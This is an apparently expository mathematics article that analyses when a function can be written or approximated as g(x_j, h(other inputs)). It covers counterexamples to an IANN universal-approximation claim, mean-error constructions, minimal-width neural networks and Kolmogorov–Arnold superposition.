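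If not, we add η(x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3) for a small number η. At any fixed setting of the other inputs, the determinant that is zero exactly when the two gradients lie on one line is a quadratic polynomial in η, with 1 as the coefficient of η². It is zero for at most two values of η, so an arbitrarily small change can make the gradient turn. The approximation error for the changed function then has some lower bound E > 0, and for any function within E/2 of it the error is at least E/2. We can therefore repeat the step for each of the other inputs, with changes too small to undo the earlier ones. The result is a function close to the original that one such term cannot approximate arbitrarily well, whichever input is isolated.

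However, the lower bound may be tiny. An analyst who can tolerate an error of 0.1 can treat Pólya and Szegő's function as exact.

### Would more latent functions help?

Letting g take several latent functions makes the form more flexible, but approximating every continuous f requires as many latent functions as there are other inputs. Suppose f equals x2 at one value of x1, x3 at the next, and so on up to xd, with linear interpolation in between. Suppose also that g depends on x1 and only d − 2 continuous latent functions. The Borsuk–Ulam theorem, which generalizes the opposite-points argument to higher dimensions, gives two opposite points on the surface of the cube of other inputs where all the latent functions agree. These points differ by 1 in some coordinate, and f equals that coordinate at one of the chosen values of x1. There, f differs by 1 between the two points while g takes the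 same value at both, so the error is again at least 1/2.

Zhang and Apley suggest a different extension, g(x_j, x_l, h(rest)), which keeps two inputs visible. With three inputs, this form is exact for every function. With four or more, it can't approximate some continuous functions for some choices of the visible pair. For example, if the visible inputs are x1 and x4, the function x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 still forces an error of 1/2.

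### What Zhang and Apley base on the theorem

Zhang and Apley use Theorem 2.1 to argue that an IANN with enough layers and nodes can approximate any continuous function. An IANN has one subnetwork for h and another for g. Both are continuous with the usual continuous activation functions, so the lower bounds apply whatever the network's size and however long it trains. On x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3, the largest error of any such IANN is at least 1/4.

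They also apply the theorem repeatedly to justify splitting h until only functions of two inputs remain. That chain begins with a single split of f, so it can't approximate f more closely than the best first split does.

Zhang and Apley also state that their disjoint active subspace hierarchical (DASH) structure can approximate any continuous function. This structure sorts the inputs into separate groups, replaces each group with a weighted sum, and nests these sums instead of the single inputs. With three inputs, it is no more general than the two-argument form, because if one weighted sum combines two of the inputs, the third is left as the isolated input. The bound of 1/4 therefore applies to the DASH structure as well.

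The counterexamples don't affect the article's fitted examples. Zhang and Apley report that for every real function they considered, at least one input gave an accurate approximation. They also recommend checking the accuracy of each fit. Without the theorem, that check is the only evidence that a particular black box is close to the two-argument form.

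## What can be approximated if errors are allowed on a small region?

A continuous h of two or more inputs always takes the same value at some pair of distant settings, which forces a large uniform error. But we can choose h so that at least one setting in every such pair lies in a region of tiny volume. The two-argument form can then approximate every continuous f as closely as we like in the mean.

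### A number for every cell

Isolate x_j and call the other inputs y1, ..., y_n, where n = d − 1. Cut the range of each into m equal intervals, which divides their box into m^n cells. Let s be a continuous staircase that takes the values 0, 1, ..., m − 1 on the successive intervals. Around each of the m − 1 cuts we leave a gap of width w, in which s climbs linearly from one step to the next. Now let

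h = s(y1) + m·s(y2) + m²·s(y3) + ... + m^(n−1)·s(y_n)

Outside the gaps, the step values are the digits of a whole number in base m, so each slightly shrunken cell has its own code number between 0 and m^n − 1. Across the gaps, h varies continuously.

For each code k, let g(x_j, k) be the value of f at x_j when the other inputs are fixed at the centre of cell k. Between k and k + 1, let g interpolate linearly in its second argument. Both g and h are then continuous.

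Since f is continuous on a closed box, we can make the cells so small that f changes by less than some chosen η between any point of a cell and its centre, whatever the value of x_j. On the shrunken cells the error is then below η. In the gaps, g lies between two values of f, so the error is at most R, the difference between the largest and smallest values of f. The gaps fill at most n(m − 1)w of the box. Hence

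mean error ≤ η^p + R^p · n(m − 1)w

We first choose m to make η small, then w to make the second term small. This works for every continuous f, every isolated input and every p ≥ 1.

The guarantee holds for any probability distribution of the inputs, even if they are dependent, because we can move the cuts slightly to places with probability zero and then narrow the gaps until they carry as little probability as we like. It also covers bounded functions with jumps, such as boosted tree models, because each of them is close in the mean to some continuous function.

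Once m and w are fixed, h doesn't depend on f, so two black boxes with the same inputs can share one h and differ only in g.

### Back to x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3

The uniform guarantee failed for this function. Suppose x1 is again the isolated input and the three inputs are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Then f has a variance of 1/18.

An obvious way to summarise x2 and x3 is by their average, h = (x2 + x3)/2. The best g in mean square averages f over all settings with the same x1 and h, and by symmetry this average is h itself. The error that remains is

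f − h = (x1 − 1/2)(x2 − x3)

The mean square error is (1/12)·(1/6) = 1/72, a quarter of the variance, so r² is 75%. The surface is a plane that doesn't change with x1, although x1 determines how much each of the other two inputs counts. The largest error is 1/2, for example at x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = 0, and no continuous h can make the largest error smaller.

On a 10 by 10 grid, we can take h = s(x2) + 10·s(x3) and make each gap 0.0001 wide, or 0.01% of the axis. A setting with x2 = 0.73 and x3 = 0.28 then gets the code 27. At this code, g is the straight line from 0.25 at x1 = 0 to 0.75 at x1 = 1, while f runs from 0.28 to 0.73. Replacing each setting by the centre of its cell loses 1/m² of the variance, which is 1% for m = 10. The gaps lose less than another 0.1 percentage points, so r² is about 98.9%.

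To achieve this, h has to be extremely steep. It climbs by 1 across a gap in x2 and by 10 across a gap in x3, so its slope reaches 10,000 in the x2 direction and 100,000 in the x3 direction. The surface g is also hard to interpret, because it is a staircase with ten steps along the edge x1 = 0 and a sawtooth with ten teeth along the edge x1 = 1.

Moving from the average to the grid raises r² from 75% to 98.9%, but it also raises the largest error from 0.5 to 0.95. When x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, f is 0 for every value of x3. As x3 crosses a gap, h has to pass through the codes of cells with all the other values of x2, so the approximation rises from 0.05 to 0.95 and falls back. This happens nine times as x3 goes from 0 to 1.

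The number of codes grows quickly with the number of inputs. The table gives r² for this function in the limit of very narrow gaps, and the number of codes the same grid would need for a function of eight inputs.

| Intervals per axis | Codes, 3 inputs | r² for x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3 | Codes, 8 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 75% | 128 |
| 5 | 25 | 96% | 78,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 99% | 10,000,000 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 99.9% | about 34 billion |

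Four codes do as well as the average of x2 and x3. With eight inputs and five intervals per axis, g must contain 78,125 separate curves. If f is a sum of the other seven inputs with weights that depend on x1, the approximation leaves at most 4% of the variance unexplained. h multiplies the last input's staircase by 5^6 = 15,625, so the slope of h exceeds 150 million when the gaps are 0.0001 wide.

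These drawbacks arise because the construction has to work for every f. A function like the harmonic wave with its amplitude isolated needs no codes, because its exact h is a short smooth formula.

### Splitting h again

Zhang and Apley justify their chain of surfaces by applying their theorem again to h. This repetition is valid for approximation in the mean. For the coded h it adds no error, because h is a sum of functions of one input. We can write h = s(y1) + h2, where h2 contains the remaining terms, and then split h2 in the same way. So the fully nested form, which uses only functions of two inputs, also approximates every continuous f in the mean. A function of 20 inputs has to satisfy 171 differential equations to have this form exactly, but it can be approximated in the mean without satisfying any of them.

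An analyst may start from another continuous h, such as one a network has learned, and replace it with an approximation. Because g is continuous, its output barely changes wherever the approximation is close enough to h, and the region where it isn't close enough can be made as small as we like. The closeness required depends on how steep g is, which the approximation's r² doesn't measure.

In the 10 by 10 example, the function 10·s(x3) + 4.5 ignores x2 and still explains 99% of the variance of h, because x2 supplies only the last digit of the code. But using it in place of h lowers the r² for f from 98.9% to just under 50%.

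### Ninety-eight per cent of a square

The isolated input can go into the code as well. Bar-Natan (2002), in *Kolmogorov’s Solution of Hilbert’s 13th Problem*, sets this as the first exercise of a guided proof. The reader gets an irrational λ > 0, a tolerance ε and a continuous f on the unit square, and has to approximate f(x, y) by

g(φ(x) + λφ(y))

with continuous φ and g. The error has to stay below ε except on at most 2% of the square. The hint is "Chocolate tablets", and the shrunken cells are the pieces of chocolate.

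To solve it, let φ take a different rational value on each shrunken interval and run continuously across the gaps. Two different cells then can't have the same sum φ(x) + λφ(y), because that would make the irrational number λ a ratio of rational numbers. λ serves the same purpose here as the factor m in h. Any percentage below 100 would also work.

The approximating functions in this exercise are nomographic, a much narrower class than the form g(x_j, h(the other inputs)) with three or more inputs. Buck proved that nomographic functions are nowhere dense when closeness is measured by uniform error. Yet for every continuous function, some nomographic function is within ε of it on 98% of the square.

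In Bar-Natan's second exercise, a single φ has to work for every continuous function f and every tolerance ε, and only g can depend on f and ε. The approximation has to hold on an area of at least 1 − ε.

### Codes without gaps

The gaps are needed only because h must be continuous. If h can be discontinuous, we can remove them and make the cells infinitely fine. We then get back the h that interleaves decimal digits, which makes the two-argument form exact for every f.

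Hilbert knew that the question becomes trivial if discontinuous functions are allowed. He had remarked in other lectures that functions of two variables are enough to build every function of three, if "function" is taken in Dirichlet's sense of any rule that assigns a value to each point. In the 1900 lecture, he stated that some analytic functions of three variables can't be built from functions of two, and Bieberbach explains that this must refer to analytic functions of two variables.

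Bieberbach's proof takes a few lines. It uses a one-to-one map φ from the square of (x2, x3) onto an interval and writes

f(x1, x2, x3) = F(x1, φ(x2, x3))

which is the two-argument form with x1 isolated. Bieberbach adds that discontinuous functions certainly occur in it.

With simple interleaving, g usually jumps too. In binary, for example, a code just below 1/2 unpacks to settings near (1/2, 1), while a code just above 1/2 unpacks to settings near (1/2, 0). *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited* (Schmidt-Hieber, 2020) removes these jumps by replacing each 1 in the interleaved binary digits with a 2 and reading the result in base three. The codes then lie in the Cantor set, the numbers between 0 and 1 that have a base-three expansion without the digit 1. The gaps in this set separate codes that unpack to distant settings, so codes that are close together always unpack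 to settings that are close together.

Schmidt-Hieber codes all the inputs, but we can code every input except x_j in the same way. If f is continuous, g is then continuous in x_j and the code, and we can extend it continuously to the gaps between codes. So every continuous f has an exact two-argument form in which g is continuous and only h is discontinuous. This h is a sum of increasing functions of one input each.

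Such a code is useless in practice because it needs too many digits. With seven coded inputs, raising the last one by 1/128 can change h by as little as 8 × 10^−24. Double-precision numbers carry about 16 significant digits, so the change would be lost to rounding.

### One number in the middle of a network

Park and colleagues use the same kind of coding to find how narrow a neural network can be. Their network has three parts:

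- The encoder keeps the first K binary digits of each input and strings them together into one number.
- The memorizer maps each of the finitely many codes to a code for the output, rounded to M binary digits.
- The decoder unpacks the output code, which matters if the function has several outputs.

If all three parts are exact, the error at any point is at most 2^−M plus the most f can change when each input moves by 2^−K.

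A ReLU network can reproduce the memorizer and the decoder exactly, since they only have to be right at finitely many codes. It cannot reproduce the encoder exactly, because the encoder jumps at the cell boundaries and a ReLU network is continuous. Park and colleagues prove that a ReLU network of width d + 1 can match the encoder everywhere except on a region of arbitrarily small volume, which is enough for mean approximation. If the network may also contain step units, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, it can reproduce the encoder exactly. With a single output, width d + 1 then suffices for uniform approximation too.

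*New advances in universal approximation with neural networks of minimal width* (Rochau, Chan and Gottschalk, 2024) adapts the scheme to leaky ReLU units, which multiply negative numbers by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 instead of setting them to zero. It shows that for mean approximation, one layer of the network can consist of a single unit, however many inputs and outputs there are. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then expands it again, can therefore reduce any number of inputs to one number and restore them with a small mean error.

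No continuous network can compress two or more inputs into one number and then restore them with a small uniform error. With two inputs from [0,1], some pair of opposite points on the boundary of the unit square gets the same number, so the network restores at least one of them with an error of 1/2 or more in some coordinate.

An IANN has a wider bottleneck, with one unit for x_j and another for h. Zhang and Apley's claim that an IANN with enough layers and nodes can approximate any continuous function is therefore true for mean error. We can take g and h from the cell construction, and ordinary universal approximation theorems provide subnetworks that are uniformly close to each. Training an IANN minimises the average squared difference from f, which is a mean error with p = 2, so the corrected theorem covers the training objective. It doesn't establish how large the network must be or whether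 training will find such steep functions.

### How narrow can every layer be?

A network can have a layer with a single unit, but not all of its layers can be that narrow. Each unit in the first layer responds to a weighted sum of the d inputs. If that layer has fewer than d units, the inputs can change in some direction without changing any of the sums, so the network's output stays the same. Cai (2022), in *Achieve the Minimum Width of Neural Networks for Universal Approximation*, proves that the width must be at least the number of inputs and at least the number of outputs. This holds for both kinds of error and for any finite set of activation functions, the functions that units apply to their weighted sums. An encoder therefore needs at least d units in its first layer and can encode the inputs as a single number only in a later layer.

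Leaky ReLU networks with one output and d ≥ 2 inputs need the same widths as ReLU networks. Cai shows that this width is d for mean approximation, and the survey *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) gives d + 1 for uniform approximation. This difference again disappears if the network can use units with jumps. According to Cai, width d is enough for uniform approximation if a ReLU network may also contain units that round down to a whole number.

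In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) uses level sets to explain why the extra unit is needed. The argument covers ReLU, sigmoid (S-shaped) and many other activation functions. If no layer is wider than the number of inputs, the network is a uniform limit of functions that first apply a one-to-one continuous map to the input space and then take a weighted sum. Every level set of such a function extends to infinity, and this remains true in the limit. So these networks can't uniformly approximate (x1 − 1/2)² + (x2 − 1/2)² on every box, because its level sets are circles.

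A closed level set is a much smaller problem for mean error. The approximation can cut a narrow channel through each circle so that its own level sets extend to infinity, and it is badly wrong only inside the channel.

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (Ren and Lim, 2026) gives another proof of the d + 1 bound, for every continuous activation function that only rises or only falls. Ren and Lim say that the proof is new but the bound isn't. With three inputs, the proof uses two rings linked like those of a chain, and a continuous function that is 0 on one ring and 1 on the other. In a network of width 3, each layer either leaves the rings linked or makes them intersect. If the uniform error were below 1/2, the weighted sum at the end would put the rings on opposite sides of a plane, where they could be neither linked nor intersecting. The error must therefore be at least 1/2.

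Ren and Lim also trained networks of width 3 to distinguish points from two thickened rings, with 30 runs at each depth. The best ReLU run classified 92.8% of the held-out points correctly. With GELU units, whose activation function falls before it rises, the best runs reached 100%. Their theorem rules out only perfect separation, although they interpret the ReLU result as a limit set by topology. Width 3 is enough for mean approximation with three inputs, so some ReLU networks of this width cut one ring open and misclassify only a thin slice of it. The remaining errors must come from training.

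Ren and Lim's experiment with linked spheres in five dimensions shows how much accuracy depends on the size of the region where the network fails. With one linked pair, the best of 100 ReLU runs reached 98.6%, which they attribute to the network being wrong only in a small patch around the link. With 50 linked pairs side by side, the best run reached 80.2%. GELU networks also fell, from 98.8% to 84.8%, so topology explains only part of the drop.

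## How many terms make the representation exact?

One term g(x_j, h(rest)) can't approximate every continuous function at every point, but a sum of such terms can represent every continuous function exactly. For example, every single term is wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere for x1x2 + (1 − x1)x3, yet this function is already a sum of two terms:

g1(x1, x2) = x1x2 and g2(x1, x3) = (1 − x1)x3

Here x2 and x3 are the latent functions. For d ≥ 3 inputs, 2d − 1 terms are enough for any continuous f, and one fixed set of latent functions works for every such f. The methods behind this number come from work on Hilbert's thirteenth problem.

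### Which version of Hilbert's problem is settled?

Kolmogorov and Arnold proved in 1956 and 1957 that every continuous function of three or more inputs on a box can be written as a finite nesting of continuous functions of two arguments. This much more general result refuted Hilbert's claim about the seventh-degree equation. Feng and Gartside (2009), in *On Hilbert's 13th Problem*, point out that a small gap remained, because the coefficients of Hilbert's equation can be any real numbers. They closed it by extending Kolmogorov's theorem from boxes to the whole space.

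Another version of the problem allows only algebraic functions, which are roots of polynomial equations whose coefficients are polynomials in the inputs. Vitushkin, in *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions* (2004), treats this version as the real problem and calls it open. It was still open when Edens and Reichstein reviewed it in *Hilbert’s 13th problem in prime characteristic* (2025). They ask how many inputs the algebraic functions need so that nesting them gives a root of the general equation of degree n with complex coefficients. One input is enough up to degree 5. Hilbert asked whether degrees 6, 7 and 8 require two, three and four inputs, respectively, but nobody has shown that any degree requires more than one.

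A black-box function need not be algebraic, so only the continuous version matters for the two-argument form.

### Latent functions with values on a tree

Kolmogorov's first result, in 1956, used latent functions whose values are points on a tree instead of numbers. A. S. Kronrod had shown that shrinking each connected piece of each of a function's level sets to a point produces a tree, a branching curve without closed loops. On a map of two hills joined by a saddle, for example, the contour line for a height above the saddle consists of two separate loops, which become points on different arms of a Y-shaped tree. For xy with x and y between −1 and 1, the tree is shaped like an X, with one arm for each quadrant. Opposite quadrants have the same values of xy but lie on different arms.

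According to the papers in Arnold's *Collected Works* (2009), Kolmogorov proved that every continuous function of n inputs is a sum of n + 1 functions whose level-set pieces are fixed in advance. Only the values on the pieces depend on the function. If we apply this to the d − 1 other inputs and treat x_j as a parameter, we get

f(x) = g1(x_j, T1(rest)) + ... + gd(x_j, Td(rest))

where each Ti(rest) is a point on a fixed tree. With three inputs there are three terms.

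A continuous real-valued h has to pass through every number between two codes, which caused the one-term approximation to fail in the gaps between cells. Using a tree helps because the latent function can return to a branch point and leave along another branch without passing through the codes on the remaining branches.

Every tree fits into a plane, so two coordinates are enough to locate a point on it. Each term then has three arguments, x_j and two coordinates that are functions of the d − 1 other inputs. We can split these coordinate functions in the same way until no function has more than three inputs. Kolmogorov thereby reduced all continuous functions of four or more inputs to functions of three. For d = 3 the step doesn't help, because the new functions also have three arguments.

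### Arnold's nine terms

In 1957 Vladimir Arnold, Kolmogorov's student, replaced each tree with three real-valued latent functions. He placed the tree in space so that any function on it is a sum of functions of the separate coordinates.

A Y-shaped tree shows how this works, and it needs only a square. Its three arms run from the centre (1/2, 1/2) to the corners (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). To write a continuous function F on the Y as a(u) + b(v), where u and v are the coordinates, we first set a = 0 for u ≤ 1/2. The values of F on the arms to (0, 0) and (0, 1) then determine b for every v. Since b is now known, the values of F on the arm to (1, 0) determine a for u > 1/2.

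Kolmogorov's trees can have infinitely many branch points. Arnold showed that three coordinates are enough for them if at most three branches meet at any point, and that the trees can be chosen this way. With three trees and three coordinates for each, every continuous function on [0,1]^3 has the form

f(x1, x2, x3) = Σ_{i=1}^{3} Σ_{k=1}^{3} g_ik(x3, h_ik(x1, x2))

with continuous g_ik and h_ik. This is a sum of nine two-argument forms, all with x3 isolated. For d inputs, the same method gives 3d terms. In Arnold's original proof the placement of the trees, and with it the latent functions, could depend on f. Arnold's full account of 1959 adds that a modified method gives one placement that works for every f.

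### Seven terms without trees

About two months after Arnold's proof, Kolmogorov (1957), in *On the representation of continuous functions of many variables*, found a stronger theorem with a much simpler proof. For every d ≥ 2 there are continuous functions φ_qp of one input, the same for all f, such that every continuous f on [0,1]^d has the form

f(x) = Σ_{q=1}^{2d+1} χ_q(φ_q1(x1) + ... + φ_qd(xd))

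Only the 2d + 1 continuous outer functions χ_q depend on f.

Each term is nomographic. One nomographic term is often not enough even with two inputs, as Arnold showed with the product xy on [0,1]^2. It is a uniform limit of nomographic functions, since (x + 1/n)(y + 1/n) is the exponential of ln(x + 1/n) + ln(y + 1/n). But suppose xy = χ(φ(x) + ψ(y)) exactly. We can join any two of the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) by a path along which xy is zero, and also by a path along which xy is positive except at its ends. If φ + ψ had different values at the two corners, it would take the value halfway between them on both paths, and χ would have to be both zero and positive there. So φ + ψ has the same value at all three corners. It must then have that value at (1, 1) too, because

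φ(1) + ψ(1) = [φ(1) + ψ(0)] + [φ(0) + ψ(1)] − [φ(0) + ψ(0)]

This would make xy equal at (0, 0) and (1, 1), where it is 0 and 1.

With two terms the product is exact. Morris writes it as

xy = exp(ln(x + 1) + ln(y + 1)) − (x + 1/2) − (y + 1/2)

where the last two parts together make up one nomographic term.

Any input of a nomographic function can be the isolated one, so Kolmogorov's theorem also gives a sum of 2d + 1 two-argument terms. Arnold wrote this out for three inputs, where it gives seven terms instead of nine. The latent functions are h_q = φ_q1(x1) + φ_q2(x2), and g_q(x3, h) = χ_q(h + φ_q3(x3)).

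Later versions need fewer different functions. The one that Morris proves, and credits to George Lorentz, David Sprecher and Jean-Pierre Kahane as well as Kolmogorov and Arnold, is

f(x) = Σ_{k=1}^{2d+1} g(λ1φ_k(x1) + ... + λdφ_k(xd))

One version of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem for d inputs uses a single outer function g, 2d + 1 inner functions φ_k and d fixed weights. We can merge the outer functions into one by adding a different constant to each inner sum, so that the sums' ranges don't overlap, and letting g equal a different outer function on each range. For two inputs, *A structured proof of Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (2021) uses 1 and √2 as the weights.

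### How overlapping grids remove the error

The one-term construction gave each cell of a grid its own code and was badly wrong only in the gaps. Several terms can correct one another's errors if their gaps are in different places. For two inputs x and y, Morris uses five grids.

We cut [0,1] into N equal intervals and use them to build five grids. For the first grid, we remove the 1st, 6th, 11th interval and so on. For the second, we remove the 2nd, 7th, 12th and so on, and we continue this way up to the fifth. Apart from shorter pieces at the ends, the remaining pieces have length 4/N. Using the same pieces on both axes gives the cells of the grid. With N = 10, the first grid keeps [0.1, 0.5] and [0.6, 1] on each axis, so it has four cells.

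Each x is in a gap of at most one grid, and so is each y, so every point (x, y) lies in cells of at least three of the five grids. For N = 10, the point (0.05, 0.62) has its x in a gap of the first grid and its y in a gap of the second, but it lies in cells of the other three.

As in Bar-Natan's exercise, we give each cell of grid k the code φ_k(x) + λφ_k(y), where λ is irrational and φ_k takes a different rational value on each piece. We can choose the rational values so that cells of different grids also have different codes.

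Scale f so that the maximum of |f| is 1, and choose N large enough that f changes by less than 1/56 within any cell. Let g be 1/7 at the code of each cell where f is positive throughout, and −1/7 at the code of each cell where f is negative throughout. Everywhere else, g stays between −1/7 and 1/7.

At a point where f is greater than 1/7, f is positive throughout every cell containing the point, so at least three terms equal 1/7. The other two may be negative, but together they subtract at most 2/7. The sum is therefore between 1/7 and 5/7, and f minus the sum is between −4/7 and 6/7. Where f is less than −1/7, the same bounds hold with the signs reversed. Where |f| is at most 1/7, the absolute value of the sum is at most 5/7, so the error is again at most 6/7. Morris uses the slightly larger bound of 7/8.

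The error left over is a continuous function, so we can apply the same step to it. However, the φ_k were built for one f and one N, and the theorem needs the same φ_k at every step and for every f. Morris gets them from the Baire category theorem. For any one f, the choices of (φ1, ..., φ5) that achieve the bound 7/8 form an open, dense set, so some choice achieves it for every function on an infinite list. We can choose the list so that every f with maximum 1 is within 1/72 of some function on it. The same five functions then leave an error of at most 7/8 + 1/72 = 8/9 for every such f.

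After n rounds the largest error is at most (8/9)^n times the maximum of |f|, so after 40 rounds it is below 1% of that maximum. The corrections to g shrink at the same rate, so they add up to a continuous function, and the representation is exact in the limit.

This proof shows that suitable φ_k exist but does not construct them. Morris credits Jürgen Braun and Michael Griebel with a constructive proof, which builds on work by Sprecher and Mario Köppen.

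Arnold explained Kolmogorov's own argument with five overlapping "towns", each made of square blocks separated by narrow streets. Each town has ever smaller copies, and the inner functions are constructed as limits that distinguish the blocks at every size. For each block, the outer function equals a third of the value of f at the block's centre. At any point, three terms then add up to almost f, and the other two together contribute at most two thirds of the maximum of |f|. With small enough blocks, each round of approximation reduces the largest error to at most 5/6 of what it was.

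Feng and Gartside carry out this proof for any number n of inputs, using 2n + 1 grids. Each of a point's n coordinates falls in a gap of at most one grid, so at least n + 1 terms are good. If each of these supplies f/(n + 1), the other n terms contribute at most n/(n + 1) of the maximum, and the error shrinks. With only 2n grids, there might be n good terms and n bad ones. Each good term would then have to supply f/n, and the bad terms together could contribute as much as the maximum, so this argument would not guarantee any improvement.

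### From 2d + 1 terms to 2d − 1

Kolmogorov's theorem treats x_j like every other input, but in the two-argument form g can depend on x_j in any continuous way. We therefore need grids only for the d − 1 other inputs. That takes 2(d − 1) + 1 = 2d − 1 grids and the same number of fixed latent functions h_i.

At any fixed x_j, f is a continuous function of the other inputs, so it is a sum of outer functions of the h_i. What we still need is a choice of outer functions that varies continuously with x_j. The grid proof supplies one. For a cell of grid i with centre c, let

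g_i(x_j, u) = f(x_j, c)/d

for all values u that h_i takes on the cell, and interpolate linearly in u between the values belonging to different cells. Then g_i is continuous in both arguments. Since f is continuous on a closed box, one cell size is fine enough for all values of x_j.

At every point, at least d terms are close to f/d, and the other d − 1 contribute at most (d − 1)/d of the maximum of |f|. With fine enough cells, the remaining error is at most (2d − 1)/(2d) of that maximum. It is again a continuous function of all d inputs, so we can repeat the step with finer cells and the same h_i. In the limit,

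f(x) = Σ_{i=1}^{2d−1} g_i(x_j, h_i(rest))

at every point of the box, with continuous g_i and h_i.

This follows from the grid proof, but neither Kolmogorov nor Arnold stated it as a theorem. For three inputs, it reduces the seven terms in Kolmogorov's theorem to five. Convergence can be slow. With three inputs, each round is guaranteed to reduce the error to at most 5/6 of its previous bound, which brings it below 1% of the maximum after 26 rounds. With ten inputs, the factor is 19/20, and the same accuracy takes 90 rounds.

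| Result | Values of the latent functions | Terms for d inputs | d = 3 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov, 1956 | points on trees | d | 3 | 10 |
| Arnold, 1957 | numbers | 3d | 9 | 30 |
| Kolmogorov, 1957 | numbers | 2d + 1 | 7 | 21 |
| Deduction from the grid proof | numbers | 2d − 1 | 5 | 19 |

We can also choose the outer functions less explicitly. Robert Bartle and Lawrence Graves proved that a continuous linear map from one complete normed space onto another has a continuous right inverse. Here the map takes a list of outer functions to the sum they produce. So whenever a fixed set of latent functions on a closed and bounded domain can represent every continuous function of the other inputs, we can choose the g_i to be continuous in x_j too.

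The result extends to domains other than boxes. Ostrand (1965), in *Dimension of Metric Spaces and Hilbert's Problem 13*, observed that Kolmogorov's proof uses only the interval's compactness and its dimension of 1. On any compact metric space of dimension n, 2n + 1 functions are enough. Suppose a black box has nine inputs, but constraints keep the eight other than x_j on a closed and bounded three-dimensional surface. Then seven latent functions suffice instead of seventeen. Hattori, in *Dimension and Superposition of Bounded Continuous Functions*, studied the same question on locally compact spaces, which can be unbounded.

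Allowing latent functions to take values in trees or other one-dimensional spaces can reduce the number of terms further. Sternfeld (1983), in *Linear superpositions with mappings which lower dimension*, proved that each such function can replace two real-valued ones, and that up to n such functions can be used this way on an n-dimensional space. With three inputs, the two inputs other than x_j fill a square, so n = 2. Five real-valued latent functions can then be reduced to three real-valued functions and one with values in a more general one-dimensional space, or to one real-valued function and two of the more general ones.

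### Why can't a smaller fixed set work?

Any fixed set of latent functions has to represent, among others, the functions that ignore x_j. If we set x_j = 0 in the sum, we get

f(rest) = Σ g_i(0, h_i(rest))

The h_i must therefore be able to represent every continuous function of the other d − 1 inputs without x_j. Morris reports that 2n + 1 is the smallest possible number of such functions for n ≥ 2 inputs, a result that goes back to Sternfeld and has a relatively short proof by Michael Levin. With n = d − 1, the representation needs at least 2d − 1 fixed latent functions when d ≥ 3. When d = 2, there is only one other input, and a single term is enough.

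One might expect d − 1 latent functions to suffice, since the other inputs themselves identify every setting. But take three inputs, isolate x1, and let the latent functions be x2 and x3. For any sum S = g1(x1, x2) + g2(x1, x3) and any fixed x1, the values at the four corners of the (x2, x3) square satisfy

S(1, 1) − S(1, 0) + S(0, 0) − S(0, 1) = 0

For f = x2x3, the same combination is 1. So the absolute values of the four errors add up to at least 1, and at least one of them is 1/4 or more. The corners form a closed chain in which neighbouring points share the value of one latent function. Arnold calls such chains zigzags, or lightning. In Arnold's finite trees, a zigzag that starts outside a countable set of points never repeats a point.

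The minimum of 2d − 1 terms holds only for latent functions fixed in advance. If we can choose them separately for each f, we have only the weaker lower bound from the Borsuk–Ulam argument. A sum of K terms is a special case of a single g that takes x_j and K latent functions, and when K < d − 1, some continuous functions cannot be written in that form. With three inputs, some functions therefore need at least two terms, and five are always enough.

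### Five surfaces instead of one

An exact sum is much harder to interpret than a single two-argument form, where each ICE curve is one cut through one surface. In a sum for three inputs, each ICE curve adds up cuts through five surfaces, and a different latent function sets the position of each cut. No single surface shows how f responds to x_j, because a rise in one may cancel a fall in another. We can also add any function of x_j to one surface and subtract it from another without changing f.

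In the one-term form, h shows which combinations of the other inputs matter. Latent functions fixed in advance can't show this, because they are the same for every black box. They are also very rough, since they must separate the cells of finer and finer grids. Arnold wrote in 1958 that such representations were of purely theoretical interest and seemed useless in practice.

A few terms chosen for a particular f can be easier to interpret. If f is linear in x_j, two terms are enough:

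f(x) = a(rest) + x_j·b(rest)

Here a is the intercept of each ICE line and b is its slope. For Pólya and Szegő's function xy + yz + zx with z isolated, a = xy and b = x + y. A polynomial of degree k in x_j needs at most k + 1 terms of this kind.

Even two terms become unwieldy if we have to split the latent functions again. If we keep splitting until every function has two inputs, a function of d inputs needs d − 1 surfaces with one term per split and 3·2^(d−2) − 2 with two. With two terms, a function of ten inputs therefore needs 766 surfaces instead of nine.

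## What can be guaranteed when g and h must be smooth?

Kolmogorov's exact sum uses latent functions that are too rough to read from a plot. Plots are easier to interpret when g and h are smooth, which here means they have at least one continuous derivative. But requiring smoothness limits what finitely many functions of fewer inputs can represent.

### Vitushkin's theorem

In 1954, three years before Kolmogorov's theorem, Vitushkin proved a result in the direction that Hilbert had expected. Feng and Gartside give the condition as

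n/q > n′/q′

When this holds, some function of n inputs with continuous derivatives up to order q cannot be written as a superposition of functions of n′ inputs with continuous derivatives up to order q′. This is true for any finite number of functions, nested to any depth.

For example, some continuously differentiable functions of three inputs can't be built from continuously differentiable functions of two. So Hilbert's guess, though wrong for continuous functions, holds for continuously differentiable ones.

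In the two-argument form, g has two inputs and h has d − 1, so for d ≥ 3 we can take n′ = d − 1. The condition then holds when q′ = q. Therefore, for every q ≥ 1, some f with q continuous derivatives is not a sum of finitely many two-argument terms whose g and h also have q continuous derivatives. The exact sum of 2d − 1 terms exists for every f only because its parts may be less smooth than f.

If we keep splitting until only functions of two inputs remain, then n′ = 2 and the condition becomes q′ > 2q/d. With eight inputs, some functions f with three continuous derivatives cannot be written as a composition of continuously differentiable functions of two inputs.

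Vitushkin's theorem concerns exact representation. For uniform approximation, smooth functions of two inputs are enough if we can use as many as we like. This is because polynomials can uniformly approximate every continuous function on a box, and every polynomial is a finite superposition of sums and products of two inputs. *Two fixed functions can approximate any continuous function* (Ismailov, 2026) shows that addition and two fixed functions of one input are enough, if we start from the inputs and apply these operations repeatedly. One of the fixed functions is 1 − t/2, and the other can be any continuous function whose graph isn't a straight line. If we choose t², for example, we get products from 2uv = (u + v)² − u² − v².

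### Too many functions to represent

According to *Metric entropy of the space of holomorphic functions* (2026), Kolmogorov later simplified part of Vitushkin's proof by counting how many functions we can tell apart at a given resolution.

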